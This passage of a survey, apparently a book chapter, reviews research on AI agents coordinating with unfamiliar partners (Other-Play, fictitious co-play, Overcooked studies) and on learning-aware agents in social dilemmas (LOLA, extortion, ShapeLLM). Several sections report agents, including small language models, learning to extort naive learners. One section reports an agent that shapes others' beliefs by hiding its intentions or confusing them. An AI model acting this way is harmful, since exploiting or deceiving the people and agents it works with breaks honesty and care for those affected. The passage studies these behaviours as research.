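The methods in the last section need a model of how people act on their goals. Natasha Jaques, DJ Strouse, Jakob Foerster and their co-authors mostly try to avoid using one. They treat cooperation with people as a generalisation problem. An agent trained under varied enough conditions should be able to work with a partner it has never met. It learns a single policy that works with many partners, so it doesn't have to compute a probability for each goal a partner might have.

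Research on working with unfamiliar partners has two overlapping names. Ad hoc teamwork means joining unfamiliar teammates of any kind, usually while learning about them during play. Zero-shot coordination originally meant the narrower problem of getting separately trained agents to play well together the first time they meet. Their designers may agree on a training method beforehand but not on a strategy. Many later papers use the two terms interchangeably.

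### Why self-play leads to private conventions

Self-play trains an agent with copies of itself. It produced superhuman programs for chess and go, even though they had never played a human. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why the same method fails in games with a shared reward. In one example, a competitive agent picks a move that guarantees it 3 points, and gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. A cooperative agent picks a move that earns 8 points if its partner plays the best move, but gets 1 when the partner does something else.

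Self-play also gives cooperative agents little reason to try other conventions once they have found one that works. That convention may be arbitrary. In the card game Hanabi, for example, agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play. Researchers therefore report both a self-play score, for an agent paired with copies of itself, and a cross-play score, for an agent paired with partners from separate training runs.

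### Other-Play

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without communicating. If they pull the same lever, both get its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9.

In a game where two agents score only if they pull the same lever, nine levers pay 1 and a tenth pays 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, so it scores 1 with itself. A stranger trained in the same way has also settled on one of the nine, but there is only a 1 in 9 chance that it is the same one, so their expected score is about 0.11. They would get 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, but self-play never chooses it because it pays less.

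Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected return, J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, maximises

E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ],

where φ is a relabelling of the game that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged, and E is the average over all such relabellings. In the lever game, φ can shuffle the nine equal levers but has to leave the odd one in place. A policy of pulling one particular lever among the nine will match its relabelled partner only one time in nine, and scores 0.11. Pulling the odd lever scores 0.9 under every relabelling, so Other-Play picks it. It would do so for any payoff above 1/9.

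In training, each copy of the agent sees the game through its own random relabelling. Hanabi players can see everyone's cards except their own, and give each other hints so that they can play the cards of each colour in order. The five colours are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them. They also tried an extra training task in which the agent predicted whether its own cards were playable. The average scores, out of 25, were:

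| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Ordinary, with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play, with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each of two agents, averaging 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. This self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play, so an agent can do well with unfamiliar agents of its own kind and still do badly with people.

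Other-Play works best when the partner's designer has followed the same reasoning. In the lever game, an Other-Play agent that meets a self-play agent always scores 0. Other-Play also needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it can leave ties between equally good strategies unbroken. Suppose two players choose between two identical levers twice, and match the first time. They will match again if both repeat their choice or both switch. Relabelling the levers doesn't turn one rule into the other, so Other-Play has no basis for choosing between them. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved that a version with an added tie-breaking rule is optimal for the problem as they formalised it. But they concluded that the formal problem must be the wrong one, since zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking.

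### Varied partners

Most work on cooperation with people has used Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from a video game. Two cooks in a small grid kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points. The five standard kitchens call for different kinds of coordination. In Coordination Ring, for instance, the cooks share a narrow loop and get stuck if they walk around it in opposite directions. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter is quicker than carrying them around it.

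Carroll and colleagues got better results with people by training the agent with a model built from recorded human play. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that training with varied artificial partners could work better still. In their method, fictitious co-play, they first trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved a copy of each before training, halfway to its final score, and at the end. They then froze these 96 partners and trained a new agent to play well with all of them. The partners varied in their conventions because they came from separate runs, and in skill because some were early versions. Because the partners were frozen, the new agent had to adapt to them.

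The agent did much better when its training included unskilled partners. Together, the agent and a program that imitated human players delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 if the agent had practiced only with fully trained partners. With partners that acted at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. In one-minute games with 114 people, agents trained with fictitious co-play scored higher than those trained with the human-model method, and people preferred them. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me" while others got stuck.

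### Varied kitchens

An agent trained this way learns to play in only one kitchen. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead trained an agent in many kitchens with itself as its only partner. S(π, π′, m) is the expected score when policy π plays with policy π′ in kitchen m. Fictitious co-play maximises the average of S(π, π′, m) over many partners π′ in one kitchen, while cross-environment training maximises the average of S(π, π, m) over many kitchens.

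Training on varied environments is still self-play, so it is surprising that it helps agents work with new partners. Jha and colleagues give a simple example in which two agents must enter different green squares. In a fixed grid, agents trained by self-play can settle on "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner that learned the opposite. If the squares and starting positions keep changing, a rule about up and down is useless, and the agents have to learn something more general. With unfamiliar partners, the resulting agent scored 0.931 on a grid it had never seen, where the best possible score was 0.955.

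Jha and colleagues wrote a program that can generate about 10^17 different kitchens for the game Overcooked. They trained an agent on generated kitchens and left out the five standard ones. In those five, the agent did better with unfamiliar partners than agents that had trained there. In another 100 new kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen using methods based on partner variety scored zero.

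Jha and colleagues also tested the agents with 80 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. The cross-environment agent scored higher than fictitious co-play but lower than E3T, a method that trains in one kitchen with a partner whose actions are partly random. People still rated the cross-environment agent as more adaptive and less frustrating, and it bumped into them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned a general norm of getting out of the way, and that adapting to people can lower the score when they play badly.

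Jha and colleagues tried varying both the partners and the kitchens by combining their method with E3T, but the average score with unfamiliar partners in the standard kitchens fell from 131 to 28. They thought the partners' random actions had made training too noisy, and that the combination would need larger networks and longer training.

### Cross-Environment Co-Play

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) reports success in training an agent with varied partners in varied environments. The method, called Cross-Environment Co-Play, first trains six agents separately, each by self-play across many generated kitchens. As in fictitious co-play, it saves early, middle and late versions of each agent. A new agent then trains with these frozen partners across many kitchens, maximising the average of S(π, π′, m)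 over both partners and kitchens.

Zhang and colleagues also added a prediction task. A recurrent neural network turns everything the agent has seen so far into an internal summary, z. One part of the network chooses the agent's action a from z. Another predicts the next state of the game, s′, from z and a. The prediction loss is

L = −E[ log p(s′ | z, a) ],

which is large when the network gave a low probability to what actually happened. Training maximises the average score minus λL, where λ sets how much the predictions matter. If the partner is about to drop an onion into a pot, the network can predict the next state only by anticipating that move. The loss therefore pushes z to include information about the partner as well as the kitchen. Unlike AssistanceZero, the agent doesn't use its predictions to search through possible moves. They only shape the summary from which it acts.

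Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on a simple foraging task in which two agents must reach the same one of two goals and stay there. When both the partner and the goal locations were new, cross-environment training alone scored about half as much as the combined method. Self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the goals moved.

On average across the five standard Overcooked kitchens, the new agent scored higher with unfamiliar partners than all the earlier methods in the comparison, even though it had not trained in any of these kitchens and the single-kitchen agents had trained in each. It also beat cross-environment training in 100 other new kitchens, where the single-kitchen agents again failed.

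The human study had 73 participants, each assigned to either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. They played one game of 200 steps with each of six agents, in random order. Scores were significantly higher with Cross-Environment Co-Play than with any of the other five, which included fictitious co-play and cross-environment training. Participants also rated it the most adaptive and the least frustrating, and said it got in their way least.

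Two things may explain why this combination succeeded where the earlier one failed. Its partners had consistent habits, with some preferring to go clockwise around Coordination Ring and others anticlockwise, while the E3T partners often acted at random. The prediction task also helped, since scores with unfamiliar agents clearly dropped without it. Zhang and colleagues did not test an agent trained without this task with people, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in the human study came from prediction. More varied partners alone cannot explain the result. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) had introduced a method for training partners with deliberately different conventions. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, those partners differed from one another more than the new method's did, but the agent trained with them scored lower.

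The new agent also seems to estimate how skilled its partner is, though it was not directly trained to. A simple classifier could predict from z whether the partner was an early, middle or late version, and it became more accurate as the game went on. When Zhang and colleagues applied the classifier to games with people, its estimates loosely matched how much Overcooked experience the participants reported.

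The agent's behaviour changed with the partner's skill too. In one situation, the nearest pot held one onion and a pot further away held two. With a skilled partner, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot and left the partner to add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it more often went to the further pot, to make sure at least one soup got started. So training on varied partners can produce a kind of inference after all. However, Zhang and colleagues say that z captures a partner's general skill better than their specific intentions.

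### State blocking

A method from earlier in the year creates variety without changing the kitchen or keeping a large pool of partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, May 2026) trains partners that lose points for entering particular states of the game. If r is the usual reward and s′ the next state, the partner receives

r − α if s′ is blocked, and r otherwise,

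where α is the size of the penalty. In practice, the penalty grows as the partner gets closer to a blocked state. A partner that has to avoid its usual route finds another way to do the job, which is often slightly worse, as a person's might be. The main agent plays the original game half the time with copies of itself and half the time with these partners, without being told which states are blocked. Blocking the place where cooks pick up dishes would make a partner useless, so the method gradually stops choosing states whose loss costs too many points.

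The effect is clearest in a game where four agents must spread out to four different goals. There are 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves but 77 with strangers, while state blocking scored 982 and 957. In Overcooked, the scores with unfamiliar partners were:

| Kitchen | Self-play | Fictitious co-play | Cross-environment training | State blocking |
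|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

Almost every method did well in the fifth standard kitchen. In a study, 40 people each played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven agents in each kitchen. State blocking had the highest average score in all five kitchens, as well as the fewest collisions per soup and the best teamwork ratings.

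Neither study tested the other's method, so these results don't show that state blocking is better than Cross-Environment Co-Play. State blocking also had an easier task, because Kang and colleagues trained it in the same kitchens they tested it in and tuned its settings for each one. It trained for 30 million steps, against 3 billion for cross-environment training, so it may be the more efficient choice when the kitchen is known. Rankings also vary between studies. Fictitious co-play beat cross-environment training in three of the four kitchens in the table, but Jha and colleagues found that cross-environment training did better on average.

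### Identifying the partner during play

Some researchers combine varied training with explicit inference. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, sorted recorded games between artificial agents into types of strategy, then trained an agent to respond to each type. During play, the agent uses each type to predict the partner's next action. It then multiplies each type's weight by a factor that is larger when the prediction was good, which in the simplest case is Bayes' rule. Finally, it shares a little of the total weight equally among all the types, so that it can adapt quickly if the partner changes strategy.

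In four-minute games with 119 participants, this agent scored higher than two agents that did not identify their partner's type. In tests with artificial partners, it also recovered when the researchers swapped the partner halfway through a game. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can generalise only to partners who behave somewhat like those in its training data. Varied training has the same limit, so an agent that explicitly infers its partner's type still needs varied training data.

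### What Overcooked leaves out

The games in these human studies lasted one to four minutes, so they show how well people and agents work together when they first meet, but not whether they would develop good habits over weeks. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) blame slow progress in the field partly on a lack of accessible software for such experiments, and offer their own.

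The kitchens are also small, and the new ones are only partly new. Jha and colleagues' generator takes its walls from the five standard kitchens and moves the pots, onions, dishes and serving points. It rejects a kitchen only if these objects end up in the same places as in a test kitchen. Zhang and colleagues used the same approach. Their agents had therefore never seen the exact kitchens in which they met people, but they had practised in rooms with the same walls.

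Overcooked may not test coordination at all. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) also trained agents on states they might reach with an unfamiliar partner, which removed much of the difficulty. They concluded that agents fail in Overcooked largely because they face situations they have never seen, and that the game is not a suitable benchmark for zero-shot coordination. Varied kitchens and blocked states may help partly because they, too, expose agents to more situations.

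Their replacement is harder. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) describes it as a game in which players see only part of the kitchen, the recipe changes at random, and sometimes only one player knows it. In some versions, a player can press a button to reveal the recipe. In others, the players have only arbitrary signals and must work out what the signals mean. Gessler and colleagues found that seeing every state in training is not enough for these tasks, and argue that agents will need to adapt during play. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested their method on these tasks.

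Players in the standard game cannot talk, although one sentence could be enough to agree on which way to walk around Coordination Ring. The game is therefore a good test of tacit coordination but a poor model of working with an assistant that can ask questions.

The designer fixes the players' shared reward in advance, but people may not care about that reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of someone who dislikes onions and wants to make only tomato soup. A fictitious co-play agent ignored this and added onions, which produced a worthless mixture. To address this, the paper includes partners with different preferences in training, even when those preferences earn fewer points. Partners with conflicting interests are a harder problem. Training with varied partners does not change the best move in a single round of the prisoner's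 dilemma, although it can help agents learn to reciprocate over repeated rounds.

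## Learning to cooperate when interests partly conflict

When the same two players play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, one player's cooperation can change what the other does later. Jakob Foerster, João Sacramento, Alexander Meulemans and their co-authors argue that agents that care only about their own rewards can then learn to cooperate without contracts, as long as they take each other's learning into account.

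### Why independent learners defect

The repeated game has many equilibria. In one, both players always defect and each get 1 per round. In another, which exists if they care enough about the future, both play tit-for-tat (cooperate at first, then copy the other's last move) and each get 2 per round. But agents that learn independently usually end up defecting.

To see why, suppose Row cooperates with probability p after Column cooperates, and with probability q after Column defects. Cooperating costs Column 1 in the current round. It also raises the chance that Row cooperates in the next round by p − q, and Row's cooperation is worth 2 to Column. If γ is the discount factor, Column gains by cooperating only when

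2γ(p − q) > 1.

When γ is 0.96, p has to exceed q by more than 0.52. If p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1, as they might be before training, this happens only about 11 percent of the time. Column therefore usually learns to defect, and Row usually does too, for the same reason. Neither player then has a reason to cooperate, because the other wouldn't respond to it.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, tested this with what they call naive learners, which adjust their own policy as if the other agent's policy were fixed. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended up with an average of 1.02 per round, almost exactly the payoff for mutual defection. (Foerster and colleagues use payoffs that are 3 lower, which doesn't change the game. The figures here add the 3 back.)

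Independent learners can do better in some games. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works out when cooperation is stable among agents that learn only from their own experience. If cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, a pair can sustain win-stay, lose-shift when γ > c/(b − c). This strategy cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round, and defects otherwise. In simulations, learners reliably found it. But in the prisoner's dilemma used here, b is 2 and c is 1, so γ would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible. Independent learning can therefore be enough only when the benefit of cooperation is more than twice its cost. Grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection, requires only γ > c/b, but random exploration during learning easily disrupts it.

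### LOLA

The method that Foerster and colleagues proposed, LOLA, is named after the title of their paper. "Opponent" here means any other agent. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) be their expected returns. A naive learner changes θ₁ by

δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂),

where ∇₁V₁ is the gradient, which shows how V₁ responds to small changes in θ₁, and δ is the size of the step. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase the return it will get after the other agent's next learning step:

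V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here η is the size of the step that the LOLA agent expects the other to take. If this step is small, the new return is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂),

where ᵀ means that the two lists of numbers are multiplied item by item and added up. The expected step Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, because what the other agent wants to learn depends on how the first agent behaves. Taking the gradient with respect to θ₁ gives the LOLA update:

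δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first term is the naive update. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how much the first agent would gain if the other changed its policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the first agent's policy affects the direction in which the other learns. Foerster and colleagues left out a further term that arises because ∇₂V₁ also depends on θ₁.

A small example shows what the second term does. Row again cooperates with probability p after cooperation and q after defection, while Column cooperates with probability y whatever Row does. Without discounting, their average payoffs per round are

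Row: 1 − (q + (p − q)y) + 2y

Column: 1 − y + 2(q + (p − q)y).

Suppose p, q and y all start at 0.5. A naive Row's payoff rises when it lowers either p or q (both gradients are −0.5), so it drifts towards always defecting. A LOLA agent in Row's place also takes into account that Column is about to cooperate less, which will lower Row's payoff, and that a higher p and lower q would give Column more incentive to cooperate. Its gradients are −0.5 + 4η for p and −0.5 − 4η for q. If η is 0.5, these are +1.5 and −2.5, so Row starts to reward cooperation and punish defection. Once p exceeds q by more than 0.5, even a naive Column gains by cooperating.

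In the full game, where both agents could respond to both players' last moves, two LOLA agents averaged 1.94 per round, and 81 percent of their strategies matched tit-for-tat. In a separate comparison, the average payoffs to the learner on the left were:

| | Partner is a naive learner | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| **LOLA** | 1.72 | 1.96 |

An agent does better with LOLA whichever method its partner uses, so selfish designers would have reason to adopt it. Foerster and colleagues also tried an agent that assumes its partner uses LOLA. It got 1.83 against a LOLA agent, less than LOLA itself got, so the extra step of reasoning gave no advantage, at least in this game.

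LOLA's main weakness is that it has to know, or assume, how the other agent learns. The basic version also needs the other agent's payoffs and exact policy. Foerster and colleagues tried estimating the policy from observed behaviour in the Coin Game, where two agents collect red and blue coins and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents with access to the other agent's exact policy took coins of their own colour about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for those that had to estimate it. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

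The assumption is also wrong when two LOLA agents meet, because each treats the other as a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent acts as if it can shape the other without having to adapt itself. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes LOLA's failures to the same behaviour, and finds that restoring the term Foerster and colleagues left out is key to making the method stable.

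### From extortion to cooperation

A selfish agent that can influence its partner's learning could use that ability to exploit the partner, so it is not obvious why the agent would end up cooperating. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) gives a three-step explanation that starts with exploitation.

A learning-aware agent that meets a naive learner learns to extort it. For example, Row could cooperate 60 percent of the time after Column cooperates, and never after Column defects. Column then gets 1 per round if it always defects and 1.2 if it always cooperates, so it learns to cooperate. Row then gets 2.4, more than it would get from mutual cooperation. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies of this kind in 2012. Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents discover them too, even when they start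 out always defecting.

When two extortionists meet and both use the strategy just described, cooperation soon breaks down and both get about 1 per round. But each now faces a partner who rewards cooperation. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by 0.6, which is worth 1.2. Both therefore gain by cooperating more, and in the experiments they moved from extortion to cooperation.

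The last step explains why the population has to be mixed. When Meulemans and colleagues trained learning-aware agents only with each other, they remained stuck in mutual defection. The agents couldn't watch a partner learn from one game to the next, so they never found out that rewarding cooperation changes how others behave. When the group also contained naive learners, the learning-aware agents cooperated with each other. Playing with naive learners moved them from defection towards extortion, and playing with each other moved them from there towards cooperation.

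The same account explains why LOLA agents can become less cooperative when they look further ahead. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from its partner's current policy. If the agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, the simulated learner still resembles the real partner, who is also trying to shape others, so both pressures are present. If the agent looks many steps ahead, the simulated learner becomes easy to influence and only the incentive to extort remains. In the experiments, LOLA agents that looked ahead 20 steps extorted naive learners but did badly with each other because both were trying to extort.

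Meulemans and colleagues also developed a learning method that does not need to know the partner's policy or learning rule. The agent remembers several games in a row, while its naive partner remembers only the current one and updates its policy after each set of B games played in parallel. An action in one game affects the rewards in that game, but it also affects the partner's update, and so the rewards in all B games that follow. The method therefore credits each action with

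(1/B) × (the agent's later rewards in the same game + its rewards in all B parallel games after the partner's next update).

An earlier method, Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), also learns over many games but gives too much weight to the current one. The two methods were compared using the same neural network and mixed group, and the agents were not told which kind of partner they were facing. Agents trained with M-FOS ended up defecting, while those trained with the new method cooperated with each other and extorted naive learners.

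The method also worked in a small game in which two players pick apples and can briefly freeze each other. The apples grow faster when someone cleans a river. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning with each other more fairly than agents trained by other methods did, but they left most of it to naive partners. Those partners were still better off than the partners of agents trained by other methods, because there were more apples and less fighting.

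### Learning within a single game

These methods treat naive and learning-aware agents as two separate kinds. In February 2026, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that one agent can play both roles. They trained agents that could remember the whole game on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half of its games with another learning agent and half with a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to work out who their partner was from its moves.

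To do well against so many strategies, an agent has to adapt during the game. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the agent's network stays the same and only the history it responds to changes. An agent that adapts this way can be extorted much like a naive learner, but over the longer course of training it can also learn to extort others. Training such agents together should therefore lead to cooperation.

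Weis and colleagues tested this with two training methods. One was a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called A2C. The other, which they developed, trains a network to predict the next moves and rewards. To choose an action a, it uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the value Q of each possible action, and then picks a with a probability proportional to

p(a | history) × exp(βQ),

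where p is the network's own prediction of what it will do. Agents trained by either method learned to cooperate with each other, on average over 10 runs with different random seeds.

Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up. Agents that played only with other learning agents ended up defecting. Agents in the mixed group also defected when told at the start whether their partner was another learner and, if not, which fixed strategy it was using. An agent with this information can learn to defect whenever its partner is another learner, without having to adapt during the game. The second test is the stronger evidence that inference matters, because it leaves the variety of partners unchanged.

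Weis and colleagues also checked each step separately. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to find the best response during a game. When they froze this agent and trained a new one against it, the new one learned to extort it. When they paired two such extortionists and continued training, both became more cooperative. With A2C, this last step was unreliable, and some pairs later went back to defecting.

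The researchers suggest that large language models could learn cooperation in the same way, because they already learn in context and their training covers many kinds of behaviour. This would require the models to respond to their partners in their own interest, which they do not always do. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), language models played a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. When scripted partners made every contribution a waste, the best choice was to contribute nothing, but none of the models did so. Two kept contributing even after the outcome was settled. An agent that doesn't adapt to its partner is hard to extort, but by the account above it also gives the partner less reason to reward its cooperation.

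### Shaping language models

Training can make a language model responsive in this way, and so open to influence. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) introduced a method called ShapeLLM and tested it on two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that played games of 20 rounds. One copy, the naive learner, saw only the last round and updated after every game. The other, the shaper, also saw how often each outcome had occurred so far and updated only after a series of five games, so it could learn how its behaviour in one game affected its partner in the next.

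In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, each player scores 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for exploiting a cooperator. Two naive learners both ended up defecting and scored 1 per round. When a shaper played with a naive learner, the shaper scored 3.96 and the learner 0.10. The shaper cooperated often at first, then less. It held that lower rate for a while to keep its partner cooperating, and finally stopped cooperating almost entirely. It did about as well against partners that started out cooperating 75, 50 or 25 percent of the time. A naive learner given a summary of past rounds did not gain the same advantage, so the shaper's advantage did not come just from having more information.

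This is worse for the partner than the extortion described above. There, Column did better by cooperating than by defecting, so giving in was rational. Here, the naive learner could have got at least 1 per round by always defecting, but the shaper took advantage of how it learned and left it with a tenth of that.

The same method could also help both players. In a stag hunt, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hunting hare, with an average payoff of 1.30. With a shaper, every pair learned to hunt stag and both players got about 3.96. Garcia Segura and colleagues also modified a prisoner's dilemma so that the shaper's reward was highest when both players cooperated. Its partner then learned to cooperate and got 2.86. These results show that a shaper can lead its partner to a good outcome when the shaper's own rewards already favor that outcome. A selfish shaper won't necessarily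 cooperate, since in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma it exploited its partner almost completely.

A shaper that exploits learners can still cooperate with other shapers. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used machine learning to find a new learning rule instead of designing one by hand. After each 20-round match, the rule updates the agent's policy using only the agent's own payoffs and the moves and rewards it has seen. It has no access to the partner's policy, payoffs or learning method.

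By the end of 50 matches, a naive learner cooperated with this agent in 92.9 percent of rounds, while the agent cooperated in only 16.4 percent. The agent achieved this by gradually changing its behaviour. When Lee and colleagues made it play its final strategy from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in 14.1 percent of rounds. Two agents that used the new rule ended up cooperating in 99.8 percent of rounds. In a tournament against other methods, the rule had the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma even though it lost six of its eight match-ups, because each player in a cooperating pair earns more than the winner of a match in which both players mostly defect.

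The cooperation between copies is weaker evidence for Foerster's view than it looks. The rule spent 40 percent of its initial training playing with itself, and in those games Lee and colleagues gave each copy the average of their two payoffs. The copies therefore had a common interest and faced no dilemma in that part of the training. The result still shows that an agent can learn to tell, from behaviour alone, when to cooperate and when to exploit.

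### Inferring whether a partner is a cooperator

Another route to reciprocity builds a conditional concern for others into the agent. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, propose an agent they call the Bayesian Reciprocator. It tries to infer what its partners value, and cares about those who seem to care about others in the same way. If Rᵢ is its own payoff and Rⱼ is the payoff of player j, it maximises

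Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σ Bᵢⱼ Rⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other players and Bᵢⱼ is the probability it gives to player j being a Bayesian Reciprocator too. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2, so the agent cooperates when Bᵢⱼ is above one half.

The agent revises this probability using Bayes' rule. Suppose Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator and meets Alice, who can pay 1 to give him 3. He starts by assuming she is a Bayesian Reciprocator with probability 0.5, selfish with probability 0.25 and altruistic with probability 0.25. He also assumes people do the opposite of what they intend 5 percent of the time. If Alice keeps her money, she is probably selfish, and the probability that she is a Bayesian Reciprocator falls to 0.09. Bob then won't help her, because 3 × 0.09 is less than the cost of 1.

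If Bob had first refused to help Alice, perhaps by mistake, a Bayesian Reciprocator in her position would also have refused, because she would have doubted Bob. Her refusal is then only weak evidence that she is selfish, and the probability that she is a Bayesian Reciprocator rises to 0.66. Bob can reach this conclusion only by considering what Alice believes about him. This could lead to an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs, which the agent avoids by assuming that both players draw the same conclusions from what they have both seen.

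Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in simulated evolution, in which players with higher payoffs were more likely to spread through a population of ten. Every interaction was a new game with different costs, benefits and choices, so strategies like tit-for-tat could not be applied. The Bayesian Reciprocator became the most common type once each pair interacted at least three times. It also did well when players met only once but could watch how others behaved. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it beat the classic strategies under most conditions. Those strategies stopped sustaining cooperation when players made mistakes more than 10 percent of the time. The Bayesian Reciprocator could tolerate two to three times as many mistakes because it becomes more forgiving as it grows surer of its partner. It was more sensitive to mistakes in what players saw, and selfish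 players took over when players watched strangers and misperceived 7.5 percent or more of their actions.

Unlike shaping, this approach needs no training on a particular game, and the reasons for the agent's choices are easy to inspect. But the agent needs a list of the types of player it might meet. Its designers also choose its values, so its cooperation does not show that purely selfish learners will come to cooperate. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the agent a "parochial cooperator" because it values only players of its own type. If it becomes certain that another player is an unconditional altruist, it stops caring about that player's payoff and exploits them, much as a learning-aware agent exploits a naive learner.

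Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that an agent can pass as a Bayesian Reciprocator only by behaving like one. This may not hold against agents that plan how to influence others' beliefs. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) combines the two approaches by applying LOLA's idea to beliefs. The agent calculates how its actions will change what others infer about it over several rounds of Bayesian updating, then acts to produce the beliefs that earn it the most reward. Depending on the rewards, this may mean encouraging cooperation, hiding its intentions or confusing the other player. The method improved behaviour in some simple mixed-motive games but was less reliable in more complex games with hidden roles.

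### Larger groups and other games

Most of these experiments use two players and games with two possible moves. Advantage Alignment, a method by Duque and colleagues, is an exception. In reinforcement learning, an agent's advantage is how much better its actions turned out than it would normally expect. The method replaces agent i's advantage at time t with

Aᵢ(t) + βγ Σⱼ [ Σₖ γ^(t−k) Aᵢ(k) ] Aⱼ(t),

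where j runs over the other agents, k runs over earlier times, and β sets the strength of the effect. If things have gone well for agent i so far, the extra term favours actions that help the others. If they have gone badly, it favours actions that hurt them. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a version that can handle more than two agents, continuous choices and incomplete information. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the method to language models, which learned to cooperate with cooperators and punish defectors, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had made them greedy.

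With more players, punishing one defector may also hurt those who cooperate, and it is harder to tell which player influenced which. Results from one game may not carry over to another. In the Coin Game, for example, the rule that Lee and colleagues discovered was ordinary reinforcement learning and did not shape its partner.

Mutual extortion does not always end in cooperation either. In the tournament by Lee and colleagues, M-FOS and a related method called SHAPER learned to drive straight ahead in the game of chicken. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because both had trained only with naive learners, which can be made to swerve. The newly discovered rule did not swerve for them either, so the cars mostly crashed, which is the worst outcome for both sides.

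## Changing the rules so that self-interest favours cooperation

Agents learn reciprocity only under suitable training, and with the wrong partners they may learn to defect or extort. Conitzer, Oesterheld, Tennenholtz and Tewolde instead assume that agents are selfish and capable, and look for rules under which such agents do best by cooperating.

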